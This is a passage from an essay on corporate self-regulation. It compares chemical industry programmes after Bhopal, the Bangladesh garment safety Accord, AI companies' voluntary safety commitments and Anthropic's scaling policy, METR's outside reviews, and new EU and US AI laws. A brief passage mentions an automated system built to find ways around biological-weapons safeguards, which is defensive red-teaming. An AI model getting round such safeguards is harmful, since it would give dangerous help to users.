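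Britain is moving the other way. In November 2026 its government promised a law that would require companies with turnover above £350 million to look for and address human rights abuses and labour exploitation in their supply chains. The proposal does not cover environmental harm. The Good Lobby's *The UK plans to strengthen corporate accountability. Is the EU falling behind?* (2026) points out that the government has not yet named an enforcer or set the penalties, and will bring in a bill only when parliamentary time allows. The EU will ban goods made with forced labour from December 2027, however carefully the seller has checked its suppliers.

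### How far CSR stayed voluntary

CSR remained broadly voluntary for about forty years after the OECD adopted its guidelines, and worldwide rules are still voluntary. The United States bans imports made with forced labour but has no general due diligence law. In France and Germany, though, large companies now have legal duties on matters they once dealt with in codes of conduct. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the European cuts a "massive rollback" but still regards the directive as a landmark, because very large companies will have to check their supply chains.

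The duties are weaker than those of a hospital that tests drugs on its patients. No official has to approve a supplier before a company places an order, and the company writes its own plan, much as an AI developer writes its own safety framework under California's SB 53. A company can follow the French law carefully and still buy from a factory where someone gets hurt. The law lets a judge ask whether the company looked for the danger and did anything about it.

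Scandal only partly explains the timing of these laws. ITT's conduct in Chile caused an international outcry but led to no binding code. Rana Plaza helped produce a law in France, where campaigners could draw on the Guiding Principles and needed to persuade only one parliament. The German case suggests that a clear test of whether voluntary action has failed also helps, since the government had set a numerical target for such action and published the result. Most voluntary schemes have no agreed test of failure, which makes it easy to argue that they need more time.

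A law also seems vulnerable between its adoption and the date when companies must obey it. During that time nobody has yet benefited from it, and companies that have not spent money on compliance have a strong reason to lobby for delay. The European directive lost much of its content at that stage, whereas the French law applied almost immediately and has kept its thresholds. The German law is a partial counterexample, because companies had been subject to it for more than two years when the government proposed, in September 2025, to end their duty to report and to limit fines to serious breaches.

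## Two industry safety programmes after disasters: Bhopal and Rana Plaza

Within three weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands were signing a contract that let trade unions take them to arbitration over unsafe factories, though no law required them to sign. After the gas leak at Bhopal, an even deadlier disaster, the American chemical industry had set up a programme that nobody outside the industry could enforce.

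### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. One company's accident could therefore hurt the others, so even careful companies had a reason to want the rest of the industry to improve.

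In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, set up the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the handling of chemicals by suppliers and customers. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had similar programmes, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

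The codes described the management systems a company should have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another.

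Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted. Michael Givel read the association's once-confidential documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, it had limited success. Congress had passed a disclosure law before the programme began and tightened the Clean Air Act a year after it started.

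### The disclosure law of 1986

Bhopal also helped to produce the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Since 1987, the Act has required manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed toxic chemical their plants release. This applies to plants that have at least ten full-time employees and either make or process 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or use more than 10,000 pounds. The EPA publishes the figures, but the Act does not limit releases.

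The chemical industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Publicity probably contributed, though other pollution rules were also becoming stricter then. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The Act also let outsiders test whether Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox warn that an industry code can act as a smokescreen, because every member can display the same badge however it runs its plants. Plant-by-plant figures let outsiders tell members apart. King and Lenox write that a study like theirs would have been almost impossible in many other industries.

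### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the EPA reports for 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

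The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The second result is less secure, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies. However, few companies had joined or left during the period, so this test was based on few changes in membership. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had failed to speed up improvement than that it had slowed it.

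As with the UN Global Compact, companies with poor records may have been more eager to join, which would make the programme look worse in a simple comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Suppose local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the codes now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing else has changed there. Researchers can then use pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana to estimate the effect of membership itself. The method works only if Dow does not carry the cleaner technology from one plant to the other, which may not always be true.

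They found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Over the same period, the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the difference seems to depend on the sample and the method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants. It found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% only in some calculations for air pollution. Neither version found the reduction the code had promised.

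The programme may have done better at preventing accidents, and it was an accident that had killed people at Bhopal. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership made accidents less likely. One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies would then have a selfish reason to follow the safety codes even if nobody checked.

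Responsible Care began requiring independent certification of all its members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says King's study with Lenox contributed directly to the programme's reform. Certification answered the complaint that members assessed their own compliance, but it left open how independent an auditor can be of the company that hires it. The same question arises for external audits of AI companies.

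### A contract drafted before the collapse

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. The bank, shops and offices on the lower floors stayed closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in. The building collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) notes that auditors had visited two of the building's factories shortly before the collapse, as part of clothing brands' voluntary checks on their suppliers.

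The remedy was already available before the collapse, as review boards were before the Tuskegee scandal. Unions and campaigners had been negotiating a binding safety agreement with brands since 2011. Gap contributed to the text, but in October 2012 it announced its own programme instead, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh Safety Accord*. Two days after the collapse, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) explained that under the draft, a company that broke its promises could face international arbitration, and the unions could enforce the result in the company's home country.

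The final version, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), is dated 13 May. Two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed for the workers. H&M, Marks & Spencer and Tesco were among the first companies, as Opinio Juris' *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (2013) reported that week. The contract ran for five years and bound each company as follows:

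1. The company had to name its suppliers in Bangladesh and require them to admit inspectors.
2. A committee appointed a chief inspector who worked for no company, union or factory. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. The committee could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
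3. The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, the workers' representatives and the companies. Within six weeks the inspector had to publish the report, along with any repair plan.
4. The company had to make the factory carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. It also had to agree commercial terms that let the factory afford them, or help in some other way, such as with a loan.
5. If a factory would not cooperate, the company had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it.
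6. If a union thought that a company had broken the agreement, the committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration.

Suppliers also had to let workers stay out of any building they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay. The inspector, like an ordinary brand's auditor, had no legal power to close a factory, but a factory that refused to make repairs could lose all the signatories as customers at once.

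### The cases and the repairs

The unions used the 2013 agreement's arbitration clause twice, beginning proceedings against one fashion brand in July 2016 and another that October, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the dispute was over whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had agreed terms that made the repairs affordable.

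The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear the claims, and ordered the parties to keep the brands' names confidential. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, so the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement. The process was slow at first because the contract had left many details open, and the tribunal did not exist until seven months after the first claim. The next version of the Accord, which took effect in May 2018, specified where arbitration would take place and who would administer it.

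IndustriALL reports that in one settlement the brand paid $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord* reports that some experts had put the average cost of repairs at $500,000 or more. If those estimates were right, the payment could have covered only a small part of the work. But an ordinary code of conduct would not have given the unions a way to demand the money.

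The programme continues under a new contract. As of 30 September 2026 it covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Inspectors had made 76,804 visits and recorded 297,126 hazards. RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives a lower total of 156,325 hazards at the factories covered in June, perhaps because it leaves out factories no longer in the programme. Inspectors had confirmed corrections to 81% of the hazards in this lower total.

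That leaves about 30,000 hazards without a confirmed repair, 13 years after Rana Plaza. Some are more recent, since inspectors found more than a third of the total on follow-up visits. A count of repairs does not measure how many deaths the programme has prevented. Accidents still happen in the industry. On 20 September 2026, a gas cylinder exploded and started a fire at a textile factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka.

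### The Alliance

Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013 instead of signing the Accord. The economist Laura Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), attributes the American retailers' refusal to the Accord's binding arbitration and the unions' role in it. The Alliance's 29 members bought most of the clothing that North America imported from Bangladesh. Their suppliers included 600 to 700 factories, which employed about 1.2 million workers.

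For a factory owner, the two programmes were much alike. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety also inspected buildings, required repairs and trained workers, and it suspended 179 factories from all its members' supplier lists. The programmes differed mainly in what the retailers owed to anyone else. The Alliance's *Members Agreement* set a goal of contributing $50 million to a safety fund over five years, but let each member decide whether to lend factories money for repairs. Each member promised not to buy from any factory that the member itself considered unsafe.

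Unions were not parties to the agreement. Maquila Solidarity Network's *Joint NGO Statement on Walmart Gap Announcement* (2013) complained that workers had no role in running the programme and that retailers did not have to pay "one cent" towards repairs. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Walmart said a worker could enforce the agreement by reporting a breach to the companies, which would then act.

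The Alliance nevertheless completed 93% of repairs and finished work at 428 factories, according to the final figures in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. That is a higher rate than the Accord's successor reports today, but it is not a fair comparison because each programme measured its own progress. The Alliance could also raise its average by suspending slow factories, while the Accord's successor has kept inspecting and finding new hazards. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that the foreign programmes had improved conditions in many factories but were not panaceas.

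The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had planned. Of the 29 members, 22 joined a successor called Nirapon. The other seven could leave without breaking any promise, since they had committed for five years. Companies that signed the 2013 Accord could also decline to renew it, but the unions could enforce it until it expired.

### An experiment with safety committees

Bangladesh changed its labour law in July 2013 to require every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee, with equal numbers of seats for managers and workers. Factory owners resisted, the government took more than two years to publish detailed rules, and enforcement was weak. The Alliance decided to enforce the law among its own suppliers and introduced the programme in stages, so Boudreau could choose at random which factories went first.

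The experiment ran in 2017 and 2018 and included 84 factories that already had a committee, at least on paper. In 41 of them, the Alliance gave four committee members two days of training and then monitored the committee closely for six months, checking whether it met, assessed risks and followed its action plan. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension. The other 43 factories waited to start the programme until the study was over. Researchers visited every factory before the programme began, about five months later, and after nine or ten months.

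At the second visit, the 41 factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on Boudreau's index of compliance with the committee law and 0.16 higher on an index of physical safety and awareness. The second effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a middle-ranked factory ahead of 56% of the others. Among the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, probably because workers or managers were more willing to record them.

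Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity. The benefits went mainly to well-managed factories. Poorly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. By the third visit, the 41 factories still followed the law better than the others, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

All 84 factories were already subject to the Alliance's ordinary checks, so the experiment measured the effect of extra enforcement. It cannot show whether the Alliance worked better than the Accord. It also cannot show how much either programme reduced deaths, because none of the factories had a fatal accident during the study. But it is unusually good evidence that companies can make suppliers obey a law the local government is not enforcing, at least while somebody is checking closely.

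### Objections to the Accord

Gap's spokesman, Bill Chandler, said in May 2013 that a binding contract could expose American retailers to large legal obligations. The Accord limited some of that risk by capping each company's contribution to running costs at $500,000 a year and sending disputes to arbitrators instead of juries. It did not cap the cost of repairs, which could exceed $1 billion across the country, although Bangladesh was exporting about $18 billion worth of clothing a year. The fear of endless litigation now looks exaggerated, since the first agreement led to only two cases, both settled, but retailers could not have known that in 2013.

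A different objection in Bangladesh was that foreign brands and Swiss-based unions had set conditions for factories whose owners had not signed the Accord. After a long legal battle, the Accord had to leave the country in May 2020, according to The Daily Star. The RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners help to govern, took over the inspections on 1 June. The brands' contract with the unions survived, but the episode showed that a private agreement cannot keep inspectors in a country if the host government does not tolerate them.

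Some supporters of workers' rights think the Accord achieved too little outside building safety. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) calls the safety gains dramatic despite long repair delays, but reports that union growth in the industry had stalled again. The Accord also covers only factories that supply its signatories. But its narrow scope probably made it easier to enforce. An arbitrator can tell whether a factory installed a fire door by the deadline much more easily than whether a company "respects human rights".

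### Why the clothing brands accepted a binding contract

Under Responsible Care, chemical companies made their promises to one another. A company had little reason to accuse a fellow member of breaking them, and nobody else had the right to make such an accusation. The Accord gave that right to unions, whose members were the people at risk. Donaghey and Reinecke also regard this as the central difference between the Accord and the Alliance. Bringing a case was still expensive, and IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges that the unions relied on a law firm, Covington & Burling, that worked without a fee.

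Clothing brands were also easier to pressure than chemical companies. Most people could not tell chemical companies apart, and few bought from them directly, whereas a shopper who disliked H&M's record could buy elsewhere. Reinecke and Donaghey argue that unions and consumer campaigners gained leverage by working together. Campaigners could threaten a brand's reputation, and unions could offer it a contract to sign.

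Public pressure seems to have pushed companies to act, but it does not fully explain which programme they chose, because Walmart and Gap were under it too. Companies' attitudes to unions and lawsuits influenced that choice. Nationality mattered but was not decisive, since the Accord's first signatories included Calvin Klein, an American brand. The ready-made contract also mattered, because brands could sign it while the disaster was still in the news. But most of the industry had not accepted the draft in the year or more since it was written, so the collapse probably made the difference.

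The people at risk also lived under different governments. Americans who lived near chemical plants had a functioning regulator and could ask Congress for a law, which it passed in 1986. Garment workers in Bangladesh had labour laws that the state barely enforced. The unions may have needed a contract with foreign companies because a statute would have done little for them.

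## What AI companies promised from 2023, and what they did

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises at the White House in July 2023. Unlike the clothing brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord, they gave nobody the right to take them to arbitration. AI companies have since made more detailed promises, and most of what outsiders know about their compliance comes from the companies themselves.

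### The eight White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out what the companies agreed to do:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outside experts as well as their own staff. The industry calls this red-teaming.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. Invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.
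4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell whether AI made a recording or an image.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail, and what people should not use them for.
7. Give priority to research on social risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

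Some of these promises are almost impossible to break. Any spending on cybersecurity fulfills the promise to invest in it, and AI companies would surely have looked for medical uses of their models anyway. The promises to test models and publish reports are more demanding, but they apply to public releases, so a company could use a new model internally without doing either.

At first, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore release a very capable model without having promised to test it. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

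The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations. But the clause does not specify whose regulations count, or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A weak law on the same subjects might give a company grounds to say its promise had expired. Nobody has needed to settle this, because a company would face no penalty for dropping a commitment early. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, and his administration added its own voluntary accord in September 2026.

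### Scoring the companies on what they published

AI companies had no disclosure duty like that of chemical plants, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relied on what the companies had chosen to publish. The paper divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each one, using documents available by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

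The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its business better.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none received full marks.

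A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not agreed to publish such evidence, apart from reports on new models. A company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Several of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Still, the need for secrecy is not a complete excuse, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the security indicators.

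High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

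The study doesn't measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, all 16 published information about their models' capabilities, which they might have done anyway because it is good advertising. The study is stronger evidence that the White House failed to arrange any way of checking the promises than that the companies broke half of them.

### The Seoul promise not to build

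The companies made a much stronger promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. AGORA lists 16 original signatories, and the total later reached 20. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

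Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could technically keep this promise by raising them. The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. This promise is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether the document exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

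In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments, including safety assessments before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with help from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as current. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial copy of the company's announcement of version 3.0, describes the policy as a set of "if-then" commitments that require a safeguard if a model has a dangerous ability.

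A capability threshold is a dangerous ability, such as being able to give serious help to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. To test for it, developers ask a model specialised questions, set it long practical tasks, and compare how well people do with and without its help. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached such a threshold. As a precaution, it released the model with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which made the weights harder to steal and made it harder for users to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. This is good evidence that a framework can influence what a company does, because Anthropic acted before it was sure it had to.

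Anthropic makes these decisions itself. Under the version of the policy in force at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model, without needing an outsider's consent, and then gave the evidence to the board and to a trust that chooses some of the directors. The company still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and it has a procedure for staff to report breaches without retaliation.

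It can also change the framework when it likes. After releasing version 3.0 in February 2026, it published four revisions by July, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes.

The current threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply than the one for weapons. It depends on whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's own progress. No single test can establish that, so the company has to judge from a combination of benchmark scores, staff surveys and forecasts.

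### What companies weakened and what they added

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause a model's development if safety measures were inadequate. It blamed a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which danger rises too gradually for anyone to act.

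The company's reasoning is plausible, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined Anthropic in the Seoul promise not to build models they could not make safe. That promise should have reduced the fear of stopping alone, but it apparently did not, probably because no signatory could make the others keep it.

Version 3.0 also separated the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. It added a public list of safety goals, some with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. For that goal, Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and judged that the system did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders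 in its reward programme. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI development should go.

Earlier revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. The next revision narrowed the group of insiders whom the ASL-3 security rules had to stop.

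Other companies have changed their frameworks too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to stop tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and to let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger as persuasion.

A company can also fall short of its commitments without rewriting them. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, 186 pages on the dangers of its models and the measures against them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security commentator, notes that in this report the company disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but an outside inspector might have found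 the gap sooner.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has done some of the closest outside checking of any AI company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and question framing.

The two reviews of the August report's main sections had quite different terms. METR's staff based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither.

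Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, for the work on automated research. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

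METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. A hospital's review board also has conflicts of interest, but it has approval power, which METR lacks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

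Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It listed some of the evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The chief inspector under the Bangladesh Accord had much more freedom to publish, because the companies had agreed in advance that every report would be made public.

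METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. The public version of the August report described the effect of AI on the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

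The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The public did not know that Anthropic was unsure which side of the threshold it was on, and learned this only because an outsider had read both versions. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

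Members of the British Parliament could not see the evidence either. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not supply the redacted material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

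### Were voluntary commitments worth having?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can adopt them quickly. Anthropic had a safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California's law required one. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk, that if-then commitments let companies prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether it is close. Karnofsky also thought voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation. This has largely happened, since California and New York now require large developers to have them.

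Companies also needed room to learn. Anthropic found its original thresholds much more ambiguous in practice than it had expected, and a law written in 2023 might have locked in a poor test. After its criticism in May, METR received much better access in August, so the company may also have learned something about outside review.

But a rule can be flexible without letting the company it restrains decide every change. NIH revised its gene-splicing guidelines repeatedly, and researchers with grants still had to follow the version in force. Anthropic, by contrast, could abandon its promise to pause as easily as it could correct a badly worded threshold. The record so far suggests that companies will voluntarily publish documents, run tests, and sometimes add costly safeguards, but are much less likely to keep a promise to stop.

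Anthropic's most recent decision complicates this judgment. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No law required the pause, and the company had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. Restraint may therefore have hurt it less than the collective action argument would predict, at least with investors.

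The delay is for six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Delaying general release does not by itself stop a company from using a model for its own research, the use that METR assessed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. He has also proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, which would mean that some of these decisions were no longer his to make.

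## Laws that turn AI safety promises into duties: the EU, California and New York

Anthropic broke no law in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. But under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer can be penalized for breaking any promise still in its safety framework. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

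All three laws require companies to write down how they will find and limit dangers and to report serious incidents to a public authority, with penalties for violations. In California and New York, a company also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. The EU reaches a similar result less directly, through a code of practice that companies choose to sign.

### What the AI Act requires

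The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

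*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

These duties are too general for an engineer to act on. The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the four duties, but must show the Commission some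 other adequate way of meeting them.

A company that signs the safety chapter must define tiers of risk, explain which risks it would accept, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must settle its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also fully assess the model's risks before release. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. At least once a year it must review the framework and record any departures from it, with the reasons.

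The law firm BCLP adds that companies must send the AI Office a report on each model before release. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### What the two states require

SB 53 requires developers to have safety frameworks and to report on new models. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law prohibits retaliation against employees who report dangers.

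New York now requires the same frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state allows only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the other main difference, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules. That office and the state's Attorney General will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

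The table puts to each law the five questions asked earlier of a drug trial and a factory.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California |
| Who writes the standard? | The company, within the Act's duties and usually the Code | The company, on topics that the law lists | The company, though a state office can add rules |
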